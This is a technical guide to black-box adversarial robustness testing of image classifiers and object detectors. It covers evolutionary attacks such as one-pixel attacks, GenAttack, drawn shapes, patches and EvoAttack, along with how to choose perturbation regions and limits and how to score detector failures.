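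On the original CIFAR-10 test images, changing one pixel was enough to make three networks misclassify 23% to 35% of the images they had classified correctly. The abstract's figure of 68% comes from another version of the dataset, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images. That experiment also included images that the networks had already misclassified before the attack.

The attack succeeded on 16% of larger photographs, measuring 227 by 227 pixels, against a different network. Each candidate still had five numbers, but the pixel could be in 51,529 places instead of 1,024, and Su and colleagues didn't increase the query budget. The number of values in a candidate is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a region is to search.

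They also compared the evolutionary search with random choices of pixel and colour, using the altered images and the same number of evaluations. Against one network, random choice succeeded on 50% of images and evolution on 69%. Evolution helped more against another network, where vulnerable pixels were rarer, succeeding on 64% of images compared with 16% for random choice.

The changed pixel usually stands out. Its colour values moved by an average of 123 to 158 on the 0 to 255 scale, depending on the network. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) spreads the change over five pixels and includes the size of the change in the fitness function, which lowers the average change to about 19 per colour channel.

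Changing more pixels also makes large photographs easier to attack. In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li represent each candidate as a set of pixel positions with a colour change for each. Crossover exchanges some positions between two parents, and mutation replaces some with positions not yet in the set. When allowed to change up to 150 pixels and make up to 5,000 queries per image, the search fooled two standard ImageNet networks on about 98% of images, changing an average of 113 pixels for one network and 131 for the other.

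The number of pixels the search may change also determines which weaknesses it can find. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a network that is vulnerable to ordinary attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. A tester who finds no failures after making large changes to a few pixels has therefore learned little about small changes to many pixels.

### Drawn shapes

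*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) evolves transparent coloured shapes that the program draws over the image. A circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A rectangle takes eight and a triangle ten. After drawing all the shapes, the program clips the result to the L-infinity limit, so only a faint trace of the drawing remains. The search keeps a single set of shapes, alters one shape or the drawing order in each generation, and keeps the new version if fitness improves.

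Williams and Li ran targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives the range across the networks.

| Shapes | Numbers to set | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 35 | 54–59% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94–99% | 893–1,089 |
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73–81% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90–96% | 1,061–1,320 |
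| 5 rectangles | 40 | 75–83% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89–96% | 1,199–1,556 |

Five shapes were too few. Using more circles raised the success rate and reduced the number of queries, even though the search had more parameters to set. With triangles and rectangles, the success rate rose at first and then fell as more were added. Williams and Li suggest that the size of the shapes explains the difference. They limited a circle's radius to about 5 pixels, but a triangle or rectangle could cover the whole image, so large numbers of them overlapped. In the same tests, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 4% to 10% of targets, and a five-pixel version succeeded on 13% to 27%.

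They also ran GenAttack with an 8 by 8 grid of noise, and even the worst setting of their own method did better. The grid has 192 values, more than five times as many as five circles. It may have been too coarse for images of 32 by 32 pixels, since GenAttack without a grid needed a median of only 804 queries on CIFAR-10 in the original GenAttack tests. Two regions with similar numbers of values can therefore perform very differently, and a tester should try more than one on a few images before choosing.

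### Salient areas

Another option is to allow changes only to the pixels that probably affect the model's output most. A tester with white-box access could find them from gradients, but one with black-box access needs a substitute for gradients.

Dai uses a separate model to outline the main object in a photograph without querying the target model. Limiting existing black-box attacks to the outlined area made their changes much less visible and lowered their success rate only slightly. Dai's own method, Saliency Attack, divides this area into blocks and keeps subdividing them to find smaller parts where changes have a strong effect.

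Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, use a proxy, a second classifier whose internals they can read, to map the areas of an image that influence the proxy's answer. The evolutionary search may change only pixels where the map is above zero. Without this limit, it could change all 150,528 values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With 10,000 queries per image, the attack reduced one network's accuracy on 2,000 photographs from 77% to zero. However, Wang and colleagues tested the map's effect separately on only one image, so the rest of their method may account for much of this result.

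Neither map comes from the target model. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, a search confined to the boat can't reveal that weakness. A tester who suspects this should also search the background, preferably in a separate run so that the results show which area caused the failure.

### Detected boxes and the pixels around them

One shortcut for attacking object detectors is to change only the pixels inside detected boxes, as the evolutionary attack EvoAttack does. This assumes that each detection depends on the pixels in its own box. Navaratnarajah and colleagues examined that assumption while developing their attack tool, BlackCAtt.

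For each detection, they looked for a minimal sufficient set of pixels, which still produces the detection when a neutral value replaces the rest of the image and contains no more pixels than it needs. Their program finds this set by covering parts of the image, querying the detector and ranking the pixels by their effect. In a sample of 5,437 images, 62.45% of the sets for YOLOv11, a fast single-stage detector, included pixels outside the bounding box. The figure was 63% for RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, and 75% for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design.

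These figures don't mean that detections depend mainly on the background. When YOLO's confidence was above 0.91, an average of 94% of the set was inside the box, and fewer than 1% of all YOLO's sets were completely outside. At confidences between 0.20 and 0.29, only 53% was inside, so weak detections relied more on their surroundings. A search limited to boxes is therefore most likely to miss failures that affect low-confidence detections.

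Navaratnarajah and colleagues then made single changes, without any search, to the part of the set inside the box or to the part outside it. They tried blur, noise, small shifts and changes in pixel values. On YOLO, changes inside the box removed the detection in 7.8% of cases, and changes outside did so in 3.3%. The successful changes outside the box were smaller, covering an average of 948 pixels, compared with 3,001 for those inside.

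The paper reports the same pattern for RT-DETR, with 163 pixels inside and 38 outside, but these figures match the averages in its supplementary results for Faster R-CNN. The supplementary results for RT-DETR show the reverse pattern, with successful removals changing about 4 pixels inside the box and 17 outside on average. Changes outside the box are therefore not reliably smaller on every detector.

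The position of the change mattered much less for false detections. Across the four kinds of change, YOLO reported a new, spurious object 2,856 times after changes inside the box and 2,708 times after changes outside it. Allowing changes only inside the box would have excluded nearly half of these failures, so a tester looking for false detections has little reason to impose that limit.

The next experiment limited established attacks to the sufficient set, both inside and outside the box. Square Attack changes randomly chosen square blocks and keeps the changes that help. Sparse-RS does much the same with a small number of individual pixels. The table shows their success rates on YOLO.

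| Attack | Failure sought | Whole image | Sufficient set only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Detection removed | 27.7% | 24.0% |
| Square Attack | Label changed | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | New detection added | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Sparse-RS | Detection removed | 76.9% | 64.1% |

The success rate was lower, but the changes were also much smaller. When Square Attack was removing detections, the share of values it changed (the normalised L0) fell from 98.7% to 7.2%.

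Finding the sufficient set takes about 2,125 extra model calls per image, while the unrestricted Square Attack needed an average of 274 queries to remove a detection. The tester can reuse the set for other attacks on the same image. For adding a new detection, restricting changes to the set reduced the average from 107 queries to 23, so the tester would need about 25 runs on the same image to save as many queries as finding the set used. The method makes sense for a tester who needs small changes, but not for one who mainly wants to use fewer queries.

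The main experiments used only images with a single detection, and none ran a full search limited to the box. They show that the assumption behind the box rule is often false, but not how many failures the rule would miss. A tester can measure this on a sample of images by running the same search in the box and in a larger region around it. For the pedestrian in the street scene, adding 10 pixels on each side and 25 above and below increases the region from 12,000 values to 27,000, which is still only 1% of the image. If the larger region produces failures that the box doesn't, the rule is too strict for that detector.

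The program should calculate the tester's chosen region once, from the original image. If it recalculates the detector's bounding boxes for each candidate, the region will move during the search and disappear when the detector stops detecting the object.

### Patches that grow

A patch is a small area that the search may fill with any pattern. It can represent something physical, such as a sticker, but the tester has to decide its position and size. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, a method that leaves both decisions to the search.

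1. Start with the smallest patch and a grid of possible positions.
2. Choose a position, favouring those whose features, such as overlap with an object, have gone with good results so far.
3. Query the detector on random variations of the pattern at that position, and adjust the pattern in the direction that lowers the detector's confidence.
4. If progress stalls for a set number of rounds, enlarge the patch and continue with the enlarged pattern.

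Step 3 estimates a gradient from queries, but an evolutionary search could enlarge the patch by the same rule. MohajerAnsari and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the confidence of the image's top label fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower. The fixed patches in the table cover 3.7% and 14.8% of the image.

| Detector | Fixed, 80 pixels wide | Fixed, 160 pixels wide | Growing patch | Median area of growing patch |
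|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 48.2% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 66.2% | 79.6% | 89.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOS | 36.0% | 55.4% | 59.1% | 8.3% |

The growing patch succeeded more often than the large fixed patch and usually ended up smaller. The choice of position seems to have contributed little. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues stopped using the features of each position, the success rate changed by at most about two percentage points, and it rose on two of the three detectors.

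The growing patch needed more queries than the large fixed one, with medians of 1,079 and 133 on YOLOv5. Elsewhere the paper gives these medians as 49 and 6, which probably count rounds of 22 queries each, since 49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 and 6 × 22 + 1 = 133.

Unlike faint noise, a patch replaces the pixels beneath it. PatchBandit requires the patch to fit inside the image but states no limit on how much of the object it may cover. If the patch hides a pedestrian completely, the detector is right not to report one. A tester should limit the overlap with the object and repeat each successful attack with a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place. If the grey patch also removes the detection, the original patch's pattern probably isn't the cause.

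### Areas that must stay fixed

The search should never change parts of the input that could not change in use, such as padding. To fit a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels into a square input, software may shrink it to 640 by 360 and add plain bars to make it 640 by 640. The bars make up 44% of the input, but no camera or attacker can alter them. If the search runs on the padded image, it may find failures that depend on noise in the bars. It is safest to change the original frame and let the normal software resize and pad it before each query.

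Overlays such as timestamps and logos should also stay fixed if software adds them after the camera captures the image. The region that may change also depends on what the assumed attacker could reach. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign can change part of the sign but not the sky, whereas noise in the camera's sensor can affect the whole frame. The tester should therefore define a region for each threat and report the results for each threat separately.

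A region rule can also limit the number and shape of the changed areas without fixing their positions. *Fooling Object Detectors* (2021), which describes a gradient-based attack, allows changes to at most 2% of the pixels (5,000 in a 500 by 500 image), in no more than ten connected regions. Pixels count as connected if they touch at a side or corner. The rule does not limit how much each pixel may change. Because the rule is exact, a program can check every reported failure against it.

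Programs usually keep areas fixed with a mask, an array the same size as the image with 1 for pixels that may change and 0 for the rest. The program multiplies the noise by the mask before adding it to the image. With a coarse grid, it must apply the mask after enlarging the noise, because interpolation would otherwise spread noise across the edge of the region. Saving the image as a JPEG can also spread changes to neighbouring pixels. Before reporting a failure, the tester should confirm that every pixel where the mask is 0 is identical in the submitted image and the original.

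### Signs that the region is too small or too large

A quick check before the search is to fill the region with random noise, at the maximum magnitude allowed, and query the model on about 20 versions. If the scores barely change, the search will have almost no score differences to select on, and either the region or the perturbation range is probably too small.

If the region is too small, fitness typically levels off early, at about the same value in several runs with different random starts, and most values in the best candidates are at the perturbation limit. Excessive selection pressure can also make fitness level off early, but separate runs then tend to stop at different fitness values. The most direct test is to enlarge the region and repeat the search with the same budget. When Su and colleagues allowed three pixels instead of one, the success rate against one of their networks rose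 from 69% to 87%.

When the region is too large, fitness usually rises slowly and is still rising when the queries run out. Successful images also contain many unnecessary changes. The tester can check for these with 64 queries by dividing a successful image into 64 blocks and restoring the original pixels one block at a time, keeping each restoration if the failure remains. If most blocks can be restored, a smaller region would have been enough for that failure. With a detector, another sign is that the search keeps disturbing objects other than the one under test.

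If the right size is unclear, the tester can start with a small region and enlarge it whenever progress stalls, as PatchBandit does. The report should list every region the search tried, including those that produced no failures, and give the smallest region in which each failure occurred. A detector that misses a pedestrian because of a 40-pixel-wide patch has a more serious weakness than one that fails only when the patch is 160 pixels wide.

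## Choosing how far the input may change

The perturbation range has to be narrow enough that the correct answer stays the same, but wide enough to include changes that could occur in use. The right range depends on the data, so a tester can't copy it from another task. Alzantot and colleagues used three different L-infinity limits in their GenAttack experiments, which the table converts to other units.

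| Images | Limit (0 to 1 scale) | Grey levels (of 255) | Largest possible L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 12.75 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, against JPEG compression | 0.15 | 38.25 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 12.75 | 25.9 |
| ImageNet, against JPEG compression | 0.15 | 38.25 | 77.7 |

The limits for undefended models matched ZOO's distortion, not human judgement, so they are no evidence that the correct labels stay the same.

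MNIST allows a larger limit because its images have high contrast. With a limit of δ, the search can lighten the dark side of an edge by δ and darken the light side by δ, which erases any edge with a contrast of up to 2δ. Handwritten digits are nearly white on black, a contrast of about 1, so a limit of 0.3 leaves a visible difference of 0.4. In a night-time photograph, a pedestrian's dark coat may differ from the background by only 20 grey levels. A limit of 12.75 grey levels can erase differences of up to 25.5, so the pedestrian could disappear.

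### Converting between scales and norms

Many programs subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before passing the image to the model. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.25 on the new scale. If a tester applies 0.05 to the rescaled values, the original image can change by only 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. This is a fifth of the intended limit, so the search may find nothing. Altering the image before rescaling is safest.

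If each of n values changes by δ, the L2 norm of the change is δ√n. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 therefore allows an L2 change of up to about 2.8 for a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and up to about 25.9 for a 299 by 299 colour image. But an L2 limit of 2.8 doesn't keep each value's change within 0.05, because the search could change seven values all the way from 0 to 1.

### Where the correct answer starts to change

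In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested how much a limit on the change to an input protects its correct label. They altered MNIST digits to try to change what people see. An automated method searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

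| L-infinity limit | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A search for model errors isn't designed to change the true label, so it will probably change it less often than a search that is. Still, GenAttack's limit of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that a digit keeps its true label.

A range that is too wide can also make a model look better than it is. One defended model was proven to have at least 87% accuracy on MNIST for any change up to 0.4. On the hand-altered images at that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept its original answers, as the proof guaranteed, even though most of the digits had changed.

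Tramèr and colleagues cite other work on how changes to photographs affect what people see. A change of 16 grey levels can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25 levels reliably fooled people, and 32 levels could turn one class into another. GenAttack's usual limit of 12.75 is below all of these, but its limit of 38.25 in tests against JPEG compression is above them all. Its successes against JPEG compression may therefore include images whose correct label had changed.

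### Which measures track human judgement

Very different changes to an image can have the same L2 norm. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. This problem arises in any photograph of a small object, because covering the object takes only a small L2 change.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, makes a similar comparison with MNIST. A 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart in L2, well below the 8.4 that noise within GenAttack's limit can reach. Their L-infinity distance was 0.996, so an L-infinity limit of 0.3 prevents changing one into the other. Goodfellow uses such examples to argue for L-infinity, but notes that L0 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) can do better in other cases.

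*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 measures with human judgements of whether an altered image was still valid. One dataset contained photographs of power-line equipment with artificial rain, fog and snow, and the other contained CIFAR-10 images with changes such as frost and reduced contrast. Mean squared pixel error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, correlated with validity at −0.23 on the power-line images and 0.04 on the CIFAR-10 images. Comparing features from a pre-trained network gave a correlation of 0.78 on the power-line images and 0.01 on the CIFAR-10 images.

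The −0.23 figure probably understates how useful pixel error was. A logarithmic version of pixel error, which puts the images in the same order, had a correlation of 0.47 on the power-line photographs. The results show that a measure that works on one dataset may fail on another, but they can't be used to choose between norms, because neither dataset contained adversarial noise and the 13 measures didn't include L0 or L-infinity. Ghobari and colleagues also warn that thresholds don't carry over between datasets.

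Some newer measures are trained on human ratings of similarity. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), these match human judgement better than norms do, but changes too small for people to see can reverse their results. A search that uses such a measure as its only limit may exploit the measure's errors, so the tester should keep a norm limit as well.

A perfect distance measure would always place images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. Such a measure is probably unattainable. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a program could use it to label any image by finding the nearest labelled neighbour, so building the measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

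### How often test generators produce invalid inputs

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label images that five programs had made to fool classifiers. They counted an image as valid if people could give it any label from the task's list, and checked separately whether that label was still the original one. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their original label.

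| Program | What it alters | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting and patches | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by slight noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | Inputs to an image generator | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Values inside an image generator | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
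| DeepJanus | Outlines of digits | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

On average, only 38% of valid house-number images kept their label. Even DLFuzz, which makes slight changes, kept the label in just half of its valid images. In the other half, the classifier's "error" may have been a correct reading of a changed or ambiguous digit. Automated validity checkers agreed with people 78% of the time, but they don't check whether the label has changed.

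Each program made only 100 images of the digit 5 for each of the first two datasets and only 20 images of pizza for ImageNet. Two assessors judged each image. They disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter of the house-number images, and the study excluded those images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) also measures validity and label preservation separately.

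As a model improves, the search has fewer genuine errors to find, so a larger share of its results will be invalid inputs, meaning images whose correct answer has changed. Riccio and Tonella (2020) found in *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* that a poorly trained digit classifier failed on digits that were still easy to read, while a well-trained one tended to fail on digits that people also found hard. Comparing two models by their failure counts, without checking that the inputs are valid, therefore understates the advantage of the better one.

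### The size of one mutation and the total range

In their 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella trace many invalid images to programs that altered pixels with no limit, or with a limit only on each single change, so small changes could add up to a large one. An evolutionary search has the same problem if the tester treats a limit on each mutation as a limit on the total change.

GenAttack's largest mutation is α times the total change allowed to a value. With a limit of 0.05 and α = 0.4, each mutation changes a value by at most 0.02, or about 5 grey levels. If a tester allows mutations of up to 0.05 but doesn't limit the total change, a value will typically have moved by 0.29, or 74 grey levels, after 100 random mutations. If each value mutates with probability 0.05, this takes about 2,000 generations, a normal length for a GenAttack run on ImageNet.

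The opposite confusion makes the search less effective. If the program treats α = 0.4 as an absolute change, seven out of eight mutations go past the range of 0.05 and clipping returns them to its edge, so the search can rarely make fine adjustments. If the program multiplies by the range twice, the largest mutation is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, which disappears when the program rounds the image.

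### Clipping, rounding and saving

Clipping must use the original image as its reference, not the parent, or the changes will accumulate again. For an L-infinity limit, the program can calculate the allowed interval for each pixel value before the search starts. With a limit of 12.75 and whole pixel values, a value of 100 can move between 88 and 112. A value of 4 can move only between 0 and 16, so the search has more room to brighten dark images than to darken them.

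Other norms need different operations. If the L2 norm of the change is 5 and the limit is 2.8, the program multiplies the whole change by 2.8/5 = 0.56. For an L0 limit, it can keep the largest changes and restore the other values.

Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so a change of 12.75 levels has to become 12 or 13, and 13 exceeds a limit of 12.75. Stating the limit as 12/255 avoids this. Rounding can also make an adversarial image stop fooling the model, because the model's error may depend on fractional values that the file can't store. The program should therefore round each candidate before querying the model.

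GenAttack succeeded against two defences, which shows that a search can still work when changes must be much coarser. One defence reduced each colour channel to 32 levels, about 8 apart, and the other compressed the image as a JPEG. However, each query went through the defence, so selection favoured changes that survived it. A failure found without compression may not survive being saved as a JPEG.

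Testers should save results in a lossless format such as PNG, then reload the file, measure the change again and repeat the query. If the deployed system receives JPEG images, the search should compress each candidate before querying the system. The limit then applies to the image before compression, because compression can push pixel values past it.

### Setting the range for a new task

The tester first measures how much the input varies naturally. For a fixed camera, this can be done by photographing a still scene 100 times and calculating the standard deviation of each pixel value. Suppose it is about 2 grey levels. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about one value in 16,000 differs from its mean by more than 8 levels, which is about 175 values in a colour frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels. A search with a limit of 8 could change all 2.8 million values by 8 levels. Sensor noise therefore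 justifies a limit of only a few levels. A wider limit needs another reason, such as an attacker who can alter the image file.

Next, the tester runs short pilot searches at several ranges, on images that won't be part of the final test, and has people label the results. Images with random noise are a poor substitute, because people can usually recognise them more easily than images altered by a search. The labellers shouldn't see the original image or its label, and they need a "can't tell" option. Including unaltered images shows how often labellers make mistakes even without any changes. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, 100 images, half the total, were unaltered, and all the labellers agreed on 98 of them. *DiffGAN* (2024) uses three evaluators per image and accepts the majority's answer.

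Suppose people find the pedestrian in 98% of unaltered images. In pilot searches with limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16 grey levels, they find it in 97%, 96%, 90% and 71% of the altered images. If the tester has decided in advance to accept a drop of at most three percentage points, the limit is 8 levels. With 200 images per limit, the margin of error on 96% is about 2.7 points, so a smaller sample couldn't support a three-point rule.

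Viewing time affects the result, because people recognise more when they can look for longer. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) describes experiments that tested how well 2,000 people recognised cars under eight kinds of image change. In the data that Ghobari and colleagues took from this work, people saw each image for no more than 200 milliseconds. The method requires the model to keep its accuracy within the range of change that people tolerate, and a program can check this requirement.

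The tester should fix the range of allowed changes before the main search. Every model fails if the changes are large enough, so a tester who keeps widening the range until the search succeeds will always find a failure.

It is still useful to run the search at several fixed ranges and report all the results. Suppose model A fails on 2% of images at 4 levels and 40% at 12, while model B fails on 10% and 20%. Either model can look better if the report gives only one range. Any change allowed at 4 levels is also allowed at 12, so the true failure rate can't fall as the range widens. If the measured rate does fall, the search at the wider range probably needed more queries.

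People should also label the failures from the main search, or a random sample of them. If 50 images fool the model and people confirm the original label for 41, the report should give both numbers. For large collections, Ghobari and colleagues trained a classifier on their 13 measures to judge the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to people. Reaching 96% accuracy required people to label 19.5% of the power-line images and 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Fazlija (2025) provides a framework for having people evaluate adversarial images made without a norm limit.

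### Text, audio and other data

Numerical distance between text inputs has little meaning, because a program may store "good" as word number 812 and an unrelated word as number 813. The tester instead needs to limit how many words may change and list the acceptable substitutes for each one. A limit on the number of words isn't enough by itself, because changing "not" to "very" in "the film was not bad" reverses the correct answer. Negations should therefore stay fixed, as should names and numbers that affect the answer.

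These limits can make the search space small. If a sentence has 20 words with five substitutes each, and at most two words may change, only 4,850 altered sentences are possible. The tester can query the model on all of them and doesn't need an evolutionary search.

In audio, a change is easier to hear when the sound around it is quiet. Suppose a recording stores samples as whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and the search may change each by up to 100. Next to speech with an amplitude of 10,000, noise of that size is 40 decibels quieter than the speech. In a pause where the background has an amplitude of 50, it is 6 decibels louder than the background. The limit should therefore rise and fall with the loudness of each short stretch of the recording.

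Sample-by-sample distance can also exaggerate harmless changes. At 16,000 samples per second, a one-sample delay changes some values of a 1,000 hertz tone with an amplitude of 10,000 by about 3,900, but a listener won't notice the delay. If such delays can occur in use, the search should have a separate delay parameter with its own range.

For other data, the range can come from past observations. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) does this for network traffic, requiring features such as the packet rate to stay within values already observed for the relevant class.

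### Physical parameters

When a simulator or graphics program produces the input, the search can change the scene instead of the pixels. For *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about 500,000 training images of 3D objects. They drew the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges, such as 0.5 to 8 units for camera distance. They then used their evolutionary method, CMA-Search, to look for failures within the same ranges.

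CMA-Search starts from a correctly classified image and draws new rendering parameters from a normal distribution around the original ones. It renders and classifies each candidate, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates where the model gives the correct label a low probability. It stops at the first misclassification or after 15 rounds. The table shows how often it succeeded on four of the seven models and the average change as a percentage of the parameters' range.

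| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Camera: success, change | Lighting: success, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71%, 1.8% | 42%, 6.5% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45%, 2.3% | 40%, 7.0% |
| ViT | 58% | 85%, 1.3% | 65%, 4.6% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86%, 1.2% | 55%, 4.5% |

The summary figure of "over 71%" applies only to ResNet18. All of these models also made many errors on ordinary images from the same ranges, so a search near a correctly classified image had a good chance of finding another error. Each success rate comes from ten runs of 20 images.

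An input within the training ranges can still be unrealistic. The camera could have any rotation, so objects could appear upside down, and people may also find some views hard to recognise. The published pseudocode has no step that rejects settings outside the ranges, although the text describes such constraints, so a new implementation needs to add one.

Engineering standards can provide a further check. Riccio and Tonella (2020) tested a self-driving system by evolving the shape of the road, which had to fit inside a fixed area and never cross itself. They then compared the roads that caused failures with American highway design guidelines. The well-trained version of the system failed almost only on roads that broke good engineering practice, while the poorly trained version failed on many valid roads.

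People may still find a pedestrian in an image at half brightness or with moderate blur, but not in one with both. The pilot images for human labelling should therefore include some with several parameters near their limits at once. If people can't label those correctly, the tester can keep the individual ranges and add a limit on the combination.

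## Scoring failures of an object detector

GenAttack ranks two candidates by looking up the target label's probability in each output. The same lookup doesn't work for an object detector, because its list of boxes can change length or order between queries. The third box may be a pedestrian in one output and a parked car in the next. Before comparing two candidates, a program has to match the boxes that refer to the same object.

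An object detector makes several decisions about one image. In a street scene with five pedestrians, an alteration can lower the detector's confidence in two of them and raise it for the other three, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as progress. Detectors also tend to return less information about each decision than classifiers do. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes detectors that give only the top label's score for each box, and places this between score-based and label-only access. GenAttack's fitness function needs more than that score, because it also uses the probabilities of all the other labels.

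Object detectors pose a scoring problem that classifiers don't have. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, then use non-maximum suppression to keep the box with the highest confidence and discard its close neighbours. Suppose a detector proposes two almost identical boxes for a pedestrian, with confidences of 0.92 and 0.88, and reports only the first. If the search lowers the first to 0.30, the detector reports the second box instead. The first box's confidence has fallen by 0.62, but the reported confidence has fallen by only 0.04.

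### Missed, mislabelled, displaced and spurious objects

A program classifies the failure in an output by matching the reported boxes to a reference list of objects by label and IoU. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detector errors, defines six error types using IoU cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.1.

| Error type | Label of the box | IoU with a reference object |
|---|---|---|
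| Classification (mislabelled) | Wrong | At least 0.5 |
| Localisation (displaced) | Correct | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Both | Wrong | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Duplicate | Correct | At least 0.5, but another box already matches the object |
| Background (spurious) | Any | Below 0.1 for every object |
| Missed | No matching box | An undetected object that the first two types don't cover |

For example, a pedestrian might be 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with a predicted box of the same size shifted to the right. If the shift is 10 pixels, the IoU is 0.60 and the detection is correct. At 20 pixels, the IoU is 0.33 and the program classifies the object as displaced. At 35 pixels, the IoU is 0.07 and the program records two errors, a spurious object and a missed pedestrian.

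*Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) uses the same cut-offs but matches boxes in order of confidence, whereas Bolya and colleagues write that the box with the greatest overlap counts as the correct detection. Suppose two boxes cover one pedestrian, the first with confidence 0.9 and IoU 0.6, the second with confidence 0.7 and IoU 0.8. The first is the correct detection under the confidence rule, and the second under the overlap rule. A fitness function that uses the matched box's confidence would return 0.9 under the confidence rule and 0.7 under the overlap rule, so the tester has to choose the rule before the search starts.

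The application determines which errors matter. Bolya and colleagues note that a tumour detector must above all recognise the tumour, since a doctor can correct the position of the box. They contrast this with a robot that grasps objects, which needs precise boxes.

The tester must also decide how many objects the detector must miss to count as failing. *LFA* (2026), which describes a monitor for detectors in automated driving, counts a frame as an error if the detector misses at least one object, because a score averaged over each label can hide individual misses. Other tests count a failure only if the detector misses every object. A detector that misses nine of ten pedestrians fails only under the first definition.

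### Human annotation or the output on the clean image

The reference list can come from human annotations or from the detector's own output on the unaltered image. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022) uses the detector's output and assumes it is correct. This needs no annotation, but it can score an improvement as a failure. If the detector labels a bin as a pedestrian in the original image but not in the altered one, the comparison records a missed pedestrian.

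Human annotation avoids this, but errors the detector makes without any attack can then inflate the attack's success rate. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attack detectors by placing coloured squares on aircraft in aerial images, and compare the output with annotations. Before any attack, their three detectors failed on 1.5% to 4.7% of the 407 aircraft, and the attack success rates include those aircraft.

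For a pre-deployment test, it is best to judge failures against annotations and attack only the objects that the detector finds correctly in the unaltered image. A person should check each reported spurious detection, because annotators can miss real objects, such as a pedestrian in the background.

### EvoAttack and the sum of confidences

EvoAttack is a genetic algorithm designed to make a detector report no objects. Chan and Cheng introduced it in 2022. Wang, Tan and colleagues had published a black-box attack on detectors two years earlier, in *An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors*. *Evoattack* (Chan and Cheng, 2025) added tests on YOLOv5 and on images for aerial vehicles.

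A candidate's fitness is the sum of the confidences of all boxes the detector reports, and lower is better. With the confidence threshold of 0.7 that Chan and Cheng used in 2022, boxes at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75 give a fitness of 2.60. The search stops when the detector reports no boxes for a candidate, or after 2,000 generations. With 16 candidates per generation, the search makes up to 32,000 queries per image.

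EvoAttack mutates only pixels inside the boxes that the detector reported in the previous generation. Once an object disappears from the output, the search stops adding noise to it. The number of pixels to mutate in each box, n, depends on the generation g:

- n = max(g/α, 1) while g is at most β
- n = A × P × g/β after that

A is the number of pixels in the box and P is a mutation rate. Chan and Cheng give the example of a box of 160 by 200 pixels (A = 32,000) with α = 15, β = 750 and P = 0.01. At generation 750, the first rule gives 750/15 = 50 pixels. At generation 751, the second gives 32,000 × 0.01 × 751/750, or about 320. They write that the search mutates 320 pixels by generation 750, but under the printed rule the number jumps from 50 to about 320 one generation later.

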